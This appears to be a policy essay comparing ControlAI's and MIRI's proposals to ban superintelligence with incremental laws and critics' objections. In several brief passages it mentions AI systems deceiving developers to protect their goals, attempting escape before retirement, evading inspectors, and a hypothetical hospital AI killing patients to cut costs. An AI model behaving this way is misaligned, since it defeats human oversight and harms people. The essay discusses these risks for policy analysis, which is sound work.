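Suppose a British company wants to train a general-purpose assistant using 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. It would need about 3,500 H100s running at full speed, so the data centre's owner would need a compute licence. The owner would check the company's identity and keep track of the hardware.

The company would then apply to AISI for a training licence. Its plan would have to match the commitments that leading AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, when they agreed to restrict development if the risks became unacceptable. The company would also have to make a safety case for the capabilities that worried the regulator and explain how it would shut the model down.

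AISI would have to refuse if the company intended to have its previous model do much of the design work on the new one, or if the company could not convincingly argue that the assistant would never help anyone make a biological weapon. The company might respond by removing the relevant science from its training data. That would make the assistant less useful, and AISI would still have to judge whether the model could work out the missing knowledge from everything else it had learned.

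If AISI approved the application, it would continue to oversee the model during training and after release. Before running the model, the company would have to show that it would not use any forbidden capabilities. If that later proved wrong, the board could order the company to shut the model down.

Other businesses could then build products on the assistant. A firm that used it to draft hospital letters would get an application licence automatically, unless it made the model significantly more capable. In the United States, the firm would also have to declare the purpose and the industry, and get any approval that hospital software normally needs. ControlAI included this to stop a company from developing a dangerous general-purpose model and seeking permission for only one harmless use.

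A company that broke the prohibitions could lose its licences. The regulator could also delete its AI systems and, according to ControlAI, "even criminally pursue" it. In extreme cases, *A Narrow Path* would also allow regulators to dissolve a company and auction its assets.

The brief gives no deadline for AISI to decide, which matters to a company paying for thousands of chips. More seriously, it does not explain how anyone would tell that an AI had surpassed human intelligence in general tasks. Miotti says scientists cannot yet measure intelligence well enough to place a model at the level of a cat, a dog or a person. He expects them to develop such a measure in Phase 2, but regulators would need it from the start of Phase 0. Without it, regulators would have to rely on test scores and the size of the training run, and probably set the limit well below human level to be safe.

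### Making national laws last

Even if Britain enforced all of this perfectly, a company elsewhere could still build superintelligence. ControlAI accepts that countries must eventually agree on international rules, but wants individual countries to legislate first and then put pressure on the rest. MIRI's Agreement starts instead with a deal between the United States and China.

ControlAI's approach could put the first countries to adopt it at a disadvantage. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour reject a ban on new American data centres partly because the United States would weaken itself economically and militarily if it alone restricted AI. They add that companies could still build dangerous AI abroad or in existing data centres. They want governments to prohibit superintelligence specifically, which would weaken a country much less. But ControlAI's licences could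 also weaken the United States, at least if American companies had to wait for permission while their Chinese competitors did not.

Phase 1 is meant to remove this disadvantage. Miotti proposes an agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, but with AI chips in place of uranium. It would monitor the world's stocks of chips and check that each country was enforcing the safety conditions, and countries would also watch one another. Miotti notes that, unlike a nuclear weapon, an AI agent acts on its own and may anticipate what inspectors will do, so he thinks it is better to treat it as an adversary.

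Countries would also have to stop the most dangerous models from spreading, so above some level of capability, companies could no longer publish a model's weights for anyone to download. Like MIRI's plan, this raises the worry of authoritarian control. Miotti answers that nobody is allowed to build a nuclear weapon in their back garden and few people consider that tyranny. He argues that surveillance would have to be far worse if dangerous AI were already in every home, because the authorities would then have to watch everyone and not just a few large data centres. That argument depends on dangerous AI needing a large data centre, so it weakens as better algorithms let people train capable models on fewer chips.

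In Phase 2, scientists would develop the measure of intelligence that Phase 0 lacks. Miotti compares this to temperature, which people could feel but not measure precisely until a few centuries ago. With a proper theory, a developer could predict an AI's abilities before training it and design it to be safe. The aim is what ControlAI calls transformative AI, which would help cure diseases and bring economic growth while remaining a tool. ControlAI does not promise that anyone would build superintelligence afterwards.

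### What critics found in 2025

In June 2025 ControlAI and Apart Research, an organisation that runs short AI safety research events, invited people to look for weaknesses in the plan. Giftson T (2025), in *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*, reviewed all six policies. He found vague definitions and concluded that the policies on AI capabilities were technically unsound. He also thought that states needed more incentive to sign a treaty, that the licensing system was inequitable, and that the plan made no provision for unforeseen extreme events. He proposed that oversight begin when factories make the chips.

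The complaint about definitions is fair because the brief leaves so much to the regulator. ControlAI could fix some of the problem with better drafting, but there would still be no way to measure general intelligence.

Another participant raised what is probably the most serious objection, which concerns how the plan would work in China. *A Narrow Path* relies on national regulators that are largely independent of politicians, because they may have to stop a project that a government badly wants. China's political system has little room for such a body. Chinese authorities tried to regulate the electricity industry independently in the early 2000s, but political pressure interfered. China's existing AI regulators tend to enforce rules in bursts, following the priorities of the state and the Communist Party. A regulator might approve one under-reported training run as a favour, then another,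 until a company was close to superintelligence.

Even if the national regulator was honest, local officials might protect a successful AI company that brings investment to their region, because they gain from economic growth. When China tried to reduce air pollution between 2013 and 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong similarly protected their factories by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors. They stopped only when the central government sent its own inspectors.

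A company might also evade the rules without official help. It could train several models below the licensing threshold, perhaps with chips bought on the grey market, and then merge them into a more capable one. This could happen in any country, but the critic thought it more likely in China, where competition is fierce and companies have weaker internal oversight.

China might also change its mind. While it depends on foreign chips, it has a good reason to comply with an agreement that gives it access to them. Once it can make enough of its own, it would lose much less by leaving. The United States, which already leads in AI, has the same temptation now. In Phase 1, *A Narrow Path* deals with states breaking their commitments, but that may be too late if states already doubt in Phase 0 that others will comply.

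The critic left open the possibility that China would take part. China regulates civil nuclear power fairly well without an independent regulator, because competent officials work inside ministries led by the Party and the IAEA inspects their work. A revised plan could ask China for the same arrangement and offer it advanced chips and a prominent role in the international research project that ControlAI proposes for Phase 1. Giving the Party more control would make it easier to discipline local officials and companies, but would not restrain the Party's own leaders if they decided to race.

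ControlAI's proposed agency already includes much of this, since international inspectors would not have to rely on a national regulator's claims. The weakness is that in Phase 0 the regulators come before the inspectors, so for a while other countries would have to trust the institutions that the critic considers least reliable. ControlAI could bring the inspections forward, but that would make Phase 0 much more like MIRI's Agreement.

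### The Direct Institutional Plan

ControlAI tries to get its policies adopted through its Direct Institutional Plan (DIP). Campaigners design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that could lead to it. They then warn every relevant person in the democratic process, including legislators, civil servants and journalists, about the danger and try to persuade each of them to take a position.

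Direct briefings make sense if ignorance is a bigger obstacle than opposition, as Miotti and colleagues believe. ControlAI adds that AI scientists and company executives have known about the extinction risk for more than a decade but have treated the technology as inevitable.

The theory would be wrong if legislators understood the danger and still refused to act, perhaps because they feared losing investment or falling behind China. ControlAI can partly test this by asking legislators to commit themselves after a briefing. In Britain it contacts parliamentarians without an introduction, briefs those who agree to meet, and asks them to sign its campaign statement. It then displays the signatories' names and photographs on its website. It also invites parliamentarians to introduce a draft bill, which it wrote with parliamentary lawyers and has presented to the prime minister's office.

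Members of the public can help by contacting their MP through a link on ControlAI's website. ControlAI also encourages people in other countries to run the same campaign themselves by approaching local officials, journalists and civil society groups. An international ban needs support in many countries, and ControlAI is too small to brief every legislature itself.

Many policy organisations prefer to build relationships with a few important officials and advise them in private, but ControlAI thinks it can do better in the open. It attributes its early British support to "clear, honest, direct engagement" instead of political manoeuvring. A politician whose photograph is on a website has more to explain if they change their mind than a private ally, who may change jobs or quietly drop the subject. Public support also shows undecided politicians that colleagues they respect have already signed.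 However, some officials who would listen in private will avoid anyone likely to ask them for a public commitment.

### What the campaign statement asks for

In its *Campaign Statement*, which is three short paragraphs long, ControlAI reports that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company chief executives have said that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. It praises specialised AI for its contribution to science and medicine, but warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It then calls on the government to keep its promise "to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

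The statement contains no request to prohibit anything and does not mention licences, thresholds or a treaty. A government could satisfy it by making companies publish the results of their safety tests. *A Narrow Path* proposes that governments ban superintelligence, restrict the use of AI in AI research and refuse permission to any developer without a safety case. Someone who signs the statement has agreed that the danger is serious enough to justify a law, but has not agreed to any of those measures.

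The mild wording probably helps attract signatures. The government had already promised binding rules, so its own MPs could sign without rebelling. The supporters include Viscount Camrose, a former Conservative minister for AI, and range from John McDonnell on the left of the Labour Party to the Conservative Sir Desmond Swayne. They seem unlikely to all agree on a detailed bill. Some of them sit in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures and could not vote on a bill at Westminster.

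ControlAI has been much more direct elsewhere. The DIP's first listed policy is a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence. In June 2026, Miotti (2026) argued in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. ControlAI therefore isn't hiding its aim from parliamentarians, who can easily look it up.

But the statement invites the half-measures that ControlAI narrowed its work to avoid. A government could pass a modest law on AI testing and tell every signatory that it had done what they asked. ControlAI would then have to persuade the same people that the law was not nearly enough.

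## The case for waiting for an incident, asking for less or not restricting AI

Many critics of MIRI and ControlAI's strategy are also worried about superintelligence. They doubt anyone can win a ban by argument alone, and some think trying will make more useful laws harder to pass. Other critics oppose bans and licences at any time.

### Waiting for visible harm

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne take the argument for waiting further than most. They suggest that it might be better to let AI accidents happen, and use one to win a ban on research into potentially dangerous systems, than to focus on preventing accidents. People who never see AI do serious harm are likely to become complacent, so if humanity needs a ban to survive, preventing small accidents could make extinction more likely.

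Few advocates would go that far, but many agree that people rarely act on a danger they haven't seen. *Warning Shots Risk in the Age of Epistemological Collapse* describes how its author ignored some unhealthy habits until a routine blood test came back bad, then changed them almost immediately despite learning nothing new about the risk. Before the incidents of summer 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic took a similar position on AI law. He thought governments might eventually need to do much more, but only if they had stronger evidence of imminent danger and knew enough about it to write suitable rules.

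The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that a proposal has its best chance when officials recognise a problem, a workable solution is ready and the politics are favourable. A crisis can bring these conditions together, but usually not for long. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), Thomas Birkland studied sudden, harmful events that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. He found that such events change which issues dominate the agenda and help advocates to mobilise, while groups that benefit from existing policy try to contain the issue. The effect depends largely on whether experts and advocates have already organised to take advantage of such an event.

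The wreck of the *Exxon Valdez* fits this account well. The tanker ran aground in Alaska in March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Congress had failed for around 15 years to agree on a comprehensive oil spill law. The law it passed in August 1990 made shipowners liable for much larger sums and required them to phase out single-hull tankers. The spill made the law urgent, but legislators could move quickly because they had already spent years arguing over drafts.

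Advocates who expect something like this for AI can prepare in the meantime. The essay *Preparing for a warning shot* recommends that people decide in advance how they would respond, because they may reason badly in a panic. It also gives reasons to expect an accident that humanity survives. Companies replace their models often, so a model with goals of its own might make a clumsy attempt to escape before its developer retires it. AI systems are also much better at some tasks than at others, so one could overestimate its chances of success.

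Someone who expects a sudden chance to pass AI restrictions, rather than a long campaign of persuasion, should keep finished proposals in reserve, avoid saying things that would reduce their influence now but might sound reasonable after an incident, and get to know officials without pressing them for commitments. ControlAI does almost the opposite when it asks lawmakers to sign a public statement soon after meeting them.

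The choice between preparing for an incident and persuading people directly depends partly on how likely a suitable incident is. Suppose preparation has a 50% chance of producing a ban if a suitable incident occurs and no chance otherwise, while direct persuasion has a 10% chance either way, the figure Miotti and colleagues give for a $50 million budget. Preparation is then the better bet if the chance of a suitable incident is above 20%. The 50% is invented and the 10% is mostly gut feeling, so the exact threshold deserves little weight. But someone who is fairly sure an incident is coming can reasonably choose to prepare for it, even if they think persuasion might work.

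The calculation assumes that people would understand the incident and that a halt agreed afterward would still be enforceable, which MIRI doubts.

### Whether people would recognise a warning

*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, by Holly Elmore, the founder of PauseAI US, describes a hypothetical AI that controls the machines in intensive care units. It kills several thousand patients because it has calculated that this would minimise costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut and another a bad software update. Relatives of one victim suspect murder. By the time investigators discover the cause, much of the public has lost interest or doesn't believe them, and a few commentators ask whether doctors should have been keeping such patients alive.

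Elmore thinks people must understand in advance what such an event would mean, recognise it quickly and see what to do next. She says that even experts have failed to do this. AI safety researchers used to agree that they would want to stop development if they ever saw a model deceive its developers to protect its goals. When an experiment at Anthropic produced something like this, they argued about whether it was really what they had meant, and the opportunity to act passed.

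Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, considers the idea of a warning shot circular in practice. People who ask for one are promising to believe in the risk once something convinces them of it, so campaigners can't tell what evidence would be enough.

Elmore's hospital story is plausible for an accident with an obscure cause. It applies much less to the *Exxon Valdez*, because everyone could see the oil and knew whose ship it came from. An AI company can also clear up much of the confusion by publishing an account of what its systems did, as OpenAI did after the attack on Hugging Face.

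People can recognise a disaster immediately and still disagree about what to do. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, many people lost trust in nuclear power everywhere and paid less attention to how badly the Soviet authorities had run that plant. That response would have disappointed someone who wanted better-run reactors.

The oil spill law largely supports Elmore's advice to start persuading people now, since Congress would have had much less to pass in 1990 without years of earlier effort. But that effort had not been enough to pass the law on its own. Her argument against waiting idly is good, but it is weaker against people who prepare for a crisis because they think they will need one.

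### Krueger's argument from nuclear weapons

David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, thinks persuasion could be enough. He told a Canadian parliamentary committee that for most of his time in AI, researchers treated human extinction as a taboo subject and feared for their careers if they raised it. Henri Mattila reports in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, an interview by a sceptic, that Krueger considers extinction more likely than not unless governments change course.

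In his essay *Warning shots*, Krueger argues that AI, unlike an oil spill, threatens politicians' own lives. He expects leaders who understand this to treat it as seriously as a possible war with a rival power. He thinks most people are inattentive or misinformed about AI, which campaigners can change. He says concern has grown very fast since the start of 2026. Job losses could also turn people against AI without any accident.

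His best example is the atomic bomb. Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt in August 1939 warning that such a bomb might be possible. In October 1941, nearly four years before the first test, Roosevelt approved a serious effort to build it based on calculations and laboratory experiments. The United States went on to spend about $2 billion. The comparison holds insofar as it shows that leaders can take a new technology extremely seriously when scientists explain what it might do.

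The atomic bomb fails as a precedent for restraint because governments did not seriously discuss controlling it until after Hiroshima. Krueger notes that the United States and the Soviet Union both said after the war that they wanted complete nuclear disarmament and disagreed only about the details. But they never resolved those details. In 1946 the Americans wanted inspections and penalties in place before they gave up their bombs, while the Soviets wanted the bombs destroyed first. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The two countries signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis had nearly led to war.

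Roosevelt also had a reason to build the atomic bomb that may not apply to AI. He feared a German bomb, and building an American one was a sensible response. A president who accepts Scher's point that a misaligned superintelligence would kill its own makers has no such reason to build one, but AI researchers disagree about that point far more than physicists disagreed about nuclear fission in 1939.

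Politicians do not always act on threats to their own lives, either. Scientists warned about pandemics for years before 2020, yet most governments were badly prepared. Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, was in intensive care with Covid about two weeks after announcing the country's first lockdown. Krueger could fairly answer that nobody would survive the disaster he has in mind, while any one politician could expect to survive a pandemic.

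Governments have occasionally agreed to ban a weapon before it was in wide use, as in 1995, when they adopted a protocol against lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently. But armies had plenty of other weapons, and no large industry depended on these lasers. A ban on superintelligence would stop some of the world's richest companies from pursuing their main objective, so the oil industry's long resistance to a law on spills is a closer comparison.

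### Asking for laws that can pass

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks advocates should stop asking for a halt even if they care only about preventing catastrophe. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published two weeks before Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he argued that people working on AI safety had two valuable assets: officials respected their expertise, and the public already supported regulation of its own accord. He feared that a popular movement would damage both.

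His evidence is the Senate's 2025 rejection of a proposal to stop states from regulating AI. Leicht says 99 senators voted against it because they believed ordinary people genuinely opposed it. If advocacy groups had organised that opposition, supporters of the proposal could have dismissed it as artificial. He also expected officials to associate serious policy organisations with protesters' worst behaviour, especially if the same donors paid for both.

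Leicht adds that a movement cannot easily change its demands, while good AI policy has to change with the technology. His example is rules built around a training threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which he considered unworkable by 2025. ControlAI proposes the same threshold for its training licence but would let the regulator adjust it.

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to stop the construction of data centres. A week after they introduced it, Leicht's *Press Play To Continue* explained why he expected such efforts to fail. The efforts draw their support from the left and right edges of American politics, but a federal bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate. Moderate Democrats such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman attacked the idea within hours. Leicht thinks others will find it useful to condemn a pause to show that their own proposals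 are not hostile to technology.

Leicht is even more worried about partial success. A coalition large enough to pass a halt would include people who care mainly about jobs, electricity prices or the power of technology companies, and these concerns have bigger constituencies than extinction does. Those people could be satisfied with a national moratorium passed in time for an election, and leave the treaty for later. Chips, money and researchers would then move to other countries, perhaps undemocratic ones. Leicht thinks a weak pause could therefore leave the world in more danger than before, whereas a weak climate law still cuts some emissions.

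*Sanders's Data Center Moratorium Is Risky Strategy for AI* similarly objects that a temporary ban on new data centres would probably not slow AI much, and that it would associate AI safety with weak environmental arguments and left-wing populism, which could make more important rules harder to pass.

MIRI and ControlAI can answer that they did not ask for this. The Agreement would bind both the United States and China, and ControlAI has argued against a data centre ban. That only partly answers Leicht's objection, which is that campaigners who make a halt popular don't get to write the version that politicians enact.

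He proposes three steps. Governments would first require companies to be open about their safety practices, report problems and protect whistleblowers, and would hire people who can use this information. They would then build a market of independent auditors to check whether companies keep their promises. Finally, they would pass narrow laws to fix the problems the auditors found. He thinks this could happen within months to years.

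### What the modest laws require

The incremental approach has already produced laws. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a tougher California bill, SB 1047. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), legislators in several states responded to the controversy by focusing more on transparency and less on companies' legal liability. Newsom signed California's version, SB 53, in September 2025.

Under SB 53, large AI companies must publish their safety protocols and risk assessments, though they can redact trade secrets. They have 15 days to tell the state's emergency services office about a critical safety incident, such as a major cyberattack or losing control of a model. The law also protects employees who report serious risks, and the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties against companies that break it. In a California Senate press release, the sponsor's office stresses that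 the law creates no new liability for harm done by AI.

New York's RAISE Act began as a somewhat stronger bill. According to Lawfare, an earlier draft would have required companies that spend at least $100 million on training to publish a safety protocol and put appropriate safeguards in place. But The New Republic reports that New York has replicated California's law, which suggests that companies' duties in New York are now mostly about disclosure. The act takes effect in January 2027. In Illinois, legislators from both parties have backed measures that would add independent audits.

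Audits matter because SB 53 sets no minimum standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger rules of the same general kind, points out in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a company could comply by announcing that it does almost nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. It could also drop any commitment it found inconvenient by publishing a new policy.

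AI companies opposed SB 53 despite its moderation. Albergotti (2025), in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, reported that they saw it as the first step towards more burdensome rules. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* lists their complaints about paperwork, trade secrets and conflicting state laws. Chris Lehane of OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that supported the bill, said that some opponents were "just never going to be happy". The bill still became law, which is better evidence for Leicht's strategy than industry support would have been.

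Lawfare also defends such laws against critics who find them badly drafted. It accepts many of the criticisms but argues that RAISE and SB 1047 are far better than the average AI bill, and that if they fail, the likely alternatives are a worse law or none. A supporter of ControlAI could reply that passing a transparency law makes stronger restrictions less likely, because legislators may then feel that the problem is dealt with.

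### The reply that these laws do not stop superintelligence

A company could obey all these state laws and still build superintelligence. *AI Safety Needs a Different Kind of Movement* compares the best policy that could pass under current political conditions to a spider's web in the path of a Boeing 747. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a point-by-point reply, asks what happens when an audit finds that a system is too dangerous. It argues that if governments would then need a global pause, they should be preparing one now. Leicht's third step is too vague to tell whether he would agree.

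The same reply accuses Leicht of assuming that politics will stay as it is. Advocates of a pause are betting that many voters and politicians will come to fear extinction, in which case the centrists he relies on would change their positions too. In *On the Political Feasibility of Stopping AI*, Krueger suggests that people underestimate what is possible because they picture how the public would react to a risk that wasn't real. Getting rid of advanced AI chips no longer sounds extreme when compared with a 10% chance of extinction within ten years.

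Leicht answered some of this in a comment. His critic expected America's national security officials to block a pause that applied only to the United States, and perhaps to push the president towards an international one. Leicht thought this prediction was far too specific, since those officials would need enough power to delay a popular law for months or years, but not enough power or interest to stop it altogether. He also denied assuming that safety advocates would have exactly enough influence to do harm. He was mostly worried that they would ruin their own reputation, which takes much less influence than steering a mass movement.

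ControlAI has some evidence about reputation. Gabriel Alfour, who devised the DIP, writes in *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* that policy experts warned ControlAI politicians would not listen to talk of extinction and superintelligence. But more than 100 British lawmakers signed ControlAI's statement in little over a year. Like Miotti, Alfour finds it harder to reach and inform politicians than to persuade them.

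That record is evidence against the prediction that blunt campaigners would be shut out, at least in Britain. It is weak evidence about Leicht's other prediction, since a legislator risks very little by signing a short statement. One reader told Alfour that attention and information may be enough to get a symbolic act, but that legislators must accept the whole argument before they will pass a law that stops companies from making a great deal of money. Alfour replied that he is trying to lead legislators through increasingly difficult public actions.

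Reporting laws could also help the campaigners. A licensing regulator would need people who understand AI systems and a way to learn about accidents, and governments can start building both now. But Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* notes that while OpenAI told the European Union's AI regulators about the attack on Hugging Face, recent assessments suggest that US state laws may be ill-equipped for such events. A reporting law that missed an agent escaping during a company's internal tests would have a serious gap, because such an escape is close to what the campaigners fear most.

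### Rejecting licences altogether

President Donald Trump wants AI developers to give the government early access to powerful models voluntarily, instead of facing licences or a collection of state rules. He set out this approach in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June. It directs agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities, so that the National Security Agency can decide which models are powerful enough to need special attention. Developers may then choose to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Trump added that these provisions do not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

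He had postponed signing an earlier version less than two weeks before. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the earlier draft would have had the government screen AI products before release, also on a voluntary basis, and that the signed order explicitly rules out treating the arrangement as a licence.

Trump's wording does not stop Congress from creating a licensing system. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists mandatory testing before release among the options Congress might consider. It warns that the voluntary scheme could fail if major developers stay out, if officials define the covered models too narrowly, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. It also mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. So the administration was willing to stop a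 particular model, even though it refused to make developers ask permission in advance. Companies may find such case-by-case intervention less predictable than a licence.

The order is about hacking, so a model could pass every test in it and still be dangerous for other reasons. ControlAI's regulator would have to consider whether a system could improve other AI or escape human control. Trump did not ask his agencies to examine either possibility.

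Trump's main reason for resisting regulation is competition. His 2025 order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, links American leadership in AI to national security and "dominance across many domains". Security Management's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order, Attempting to Penalize States’ Regulatory Efforts* quotes his warning that China would easily catch up if American companies had to follow 50 different sets of rules. This is a good argument against differing state laws and, to some extent, against national licences. It does not apply to a treaty that binds China equally, although sceptics may doubt that China would comply. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* replies that nobody wins a race that probably ends in extinction, but this will not persuade a leader who thinks extinction very unlikely.

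Some opponents are more afraid of the government that would enforce a halt than of AI. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that a worldwide pause was very unlikely, and that she would oppose one even if it were achievable because maintaining it would require a global government. An op-ed carried by ArcaMax makes a similar argument against the more limited data centre moratorium, saying that limiting construction "rations progress through politics" and gives power to whoever issues the permits. Campaigners answer that the present course is more dangerous, which again depends on how likely extinction is.

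Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* warns that the campaign could backfire. If campaigners convince the American government that AI holds the key to humanity's future and is too dangerous to leave to private companies, the government might decide to build it instead of stopping it, much as Roosevelt did with the atomic bomb. The campaigners' best protection against this is to emphasise that nobody can control superintelligence, because a warning about its power alone would also give the government a reason to build it. The article also doubts that going slower would make anyone more careful.

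Restrictions can also deprive people of benefits. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania caused no known deaths, but American regulators made nuclear plants steadily more expensive to build and authorised no new reactor construction from then until 2012. Utilities had been cancelling orders before the accident, so regulation only partly explains the lack of new construction. The American economy kept growing, using other sources of energy. MIRI and ControlAI would say that the economy could also keep growing without superintelligence, using existing AI.

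The ArcaMax op-ed also cites past experience as reassurance. In March 2023 more than 31,000 people signed a letter asking AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The companies carried on, and three years later nothing had fundamentally broken. This is a fair criticism of anyone who expected a disaster by then. It is a weaker criticism of MIRI, which expects the worst failures from systems much more capable than any that existed in 2026. The op-ed also came out before the incidents of summer 2026.

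The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a more careful version of this doubt in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations adapt slowly even when technology improves quickly. That would leave time to develop ordinary safeguards, such as audits and limits on what an AI can access. They prefer measures that help society withstand accidents and misuse, and warn that restricting AI to a few licensed companies would concentrate power and make a single failure more damaging.

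*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* accuses Narayanan and Kapoor, along with other critics of a pause, of saying they take extinction seriously and then ignoring it when they discuss policy. This is unfair to Narayanan and Kapoor, who give reasons for thinking people would remain in control. But those reasons depend heavily on AI spreading slowly, and a company can use a new model in its own research as soon as it finishes training it, without waiting for hospitals or banks to adapt. ControlAI's ban on AI improving AI is aimed at this kind of use.

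## How the public received the book and media campaign

MIRI's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, went on sale on 16 September 2025, and its authors spent the following months giving interviews about it. By then, ControlAI had been working with journalists and online video makers for most of a year. Both organisations reached large audiences, but it is much less clear whether they changed anyone's mind.

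### How the book sold

The book reached number 7 on the *New York Times* list for combined print and e-book nonfiction and number 8 for hardcover nonfiction, according to *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*, a post on the forum LessWrong. These rankings compare the book only with others on sale at the same time, and MIRI has reported them in its updates without giving the number of copies sold. One commenter on the post didn't see what the list signified, since the book had few Amazon reviews. Another thought that bookshops consider the list when deciding what to stock, in which case a high ranking would help sell more copies.

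MIRI's existing supporters helped make the book a bestseller. In a newsletter asking them to do the same for a documentary, MIRI (2026) wrote that without their help "we might never have gotten on The New York Times bestseller list". Enlisting supporters was a sensible way to bring the book to other people's attention, but it makes the ranking poor evidence of how many people outside that group bought it.

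Although the book lost money, MIRI expanded its publicity work. Its median budget for 2026 included $3.2 million for outreach, with $2 million for staff and $1.2 million for programmes. By March 2026 its communications team had grown from 5 people to 13. By the end of June the book was available in seven other languages, including Spanish, Japanese and Korean, and MIRI expected German and Mandarin editions later in the year. The Mandarin edition matters most to MIRI's plan because a halt needs China's agreement.

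### Reviews and endorsements

The *New Yorker*, the *Guardian* and Audible included the book in their best-of-2025 lists. MIRI acknowledged that journalists' reactions were often polarised, with some calling the book a must-read and others dismissing it.

Some of the harshest criticism came from people who already follow AI safety closely. In Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier found the book more accessible than Yudkowsky and Soares's earlier writing but "significantly less coherent". She objected that Yudkowsky formed his views when he expected programmers to write AI by hand, and that he and Soares reached the same conclusions about modern systems, which work completely differently. Developers train modern systems on human writing, and Collier thought this might give the systems some human values.

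A commenter quoted her review beneath MIRI's fundraising appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, and a MIRI employee replied that the type of AI had never been central to the argument. He thought any system powerful enough to do what people want from superintelligence would be very hard to make safe, and that modern methods make this worse because nobody understands what they produce. He added that the book and its online supplement had already answered the point about human writing. Another commenter was unconvinced, writing that an argument that superintelligence would be hard to make safe does not show that it would almost certainly kill everyone.

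MIRI also sought endorsements from people policymakers might trust on security. Soares lists several who responded to advance copies. Jon Wolfsthal, a former special assistant to the president for national security affairs, found the book's argument about extinction compelling and called for governments to act collectively. Fiona Hill and R.P. Eddy, who had both worked at the White House National Security Council, praised the book as a warning. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, was "skeptical that the current trajectory of AI development will lead to human extinction" but thought the book's proposals for global guardrails deserved serious consideration.

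Organisations publish the endorsements that help them, so this list cannot show what security officials think in general. Shanahan's endorsement is the most informative because he disagreed with the central claim. MIRI had assumed that nobody would support shutting down an industry unless they believed superintelligence would kill everyone, but Shanahan was willing to consider strong measures as a precaution. He did not say he would support a halt.

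### Interviews, films and videos

Yudkowsky and Soares appeared on CNN, ABC, NPR and CBS, and on podcasts including *The Ezra Klein Show* and Sam Harris's *Making Sense*, according to MIRI (2025). MIRI said these appearances received millions of views. An invitation did not necessarily mean that the host agreed with them. On the Carnegie Endowment's podcast, for example, Jon Bateman introduced Soares as "one of the world's leading AI doomers" before questioning him about a worldwide freeze.

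The publicity continued into 2026. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), an update from the end of June, lists an opinion piece in *The Hill*, a Fox News segment and a clip of a Soares talk that spread widely on TikTok. Soares also joined a panel debate hosted by the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, who closed by declaring his support for a treaty banning superintelligence.

*The AI Doc*, a documentary that includes an interview with Yudkowsky, opened in American cinemas in March 2026. MIRI's only role in making the film was to supply two interviewees, but it urged supporters to buy tickets for the opening weekend. The film sold around 80,000 tickets in ten days, which its makers told MIRI was more than a typical documentary sells in its whole run. MIRI still judged that the film "hasn't reached a critical mass".

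In the same update, MIRI announced AI StopWatch, a daily news service that covers jobs, robots and privacy as well as extinction. MIRI hoped that readers who came for those subjects would become more willing to consider its long-term warnings. This is a noticeable change, since MIRI's president, Soares, had advised against using more familiar problems to introduce the risk of extinction. The change is only partial, because he objected mainly to campaigners hiding what they believed, and StopWatch's writers are supposed to give their honest opinions.

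ControlAI has relied more on other people's audiences. ControlAI (2026) counts 18 media publications that resulted from its work between December 2024 and January 2026, and 14 videos made with creators who together have more than 20 million subscribers. Its own newsletter had over 121,000 subscribers by March 2026, according to Longterm Wiki's *ControlAI News*.

The figure of 20 million adds up the creators' subscribers, so someone who follows three of them counts three times, and many subscribers skip any given video. Even an exact count of viewers would not measure what they thought before and after watching, or whether they remembered any of it a month later. ControlAI also decided for itself which of the 18 publications resulted from its work. More than 30,000 people used its online tools to contact their legislators, which is somewhat better evidence of engagement, though they may already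 have been worried about AI.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

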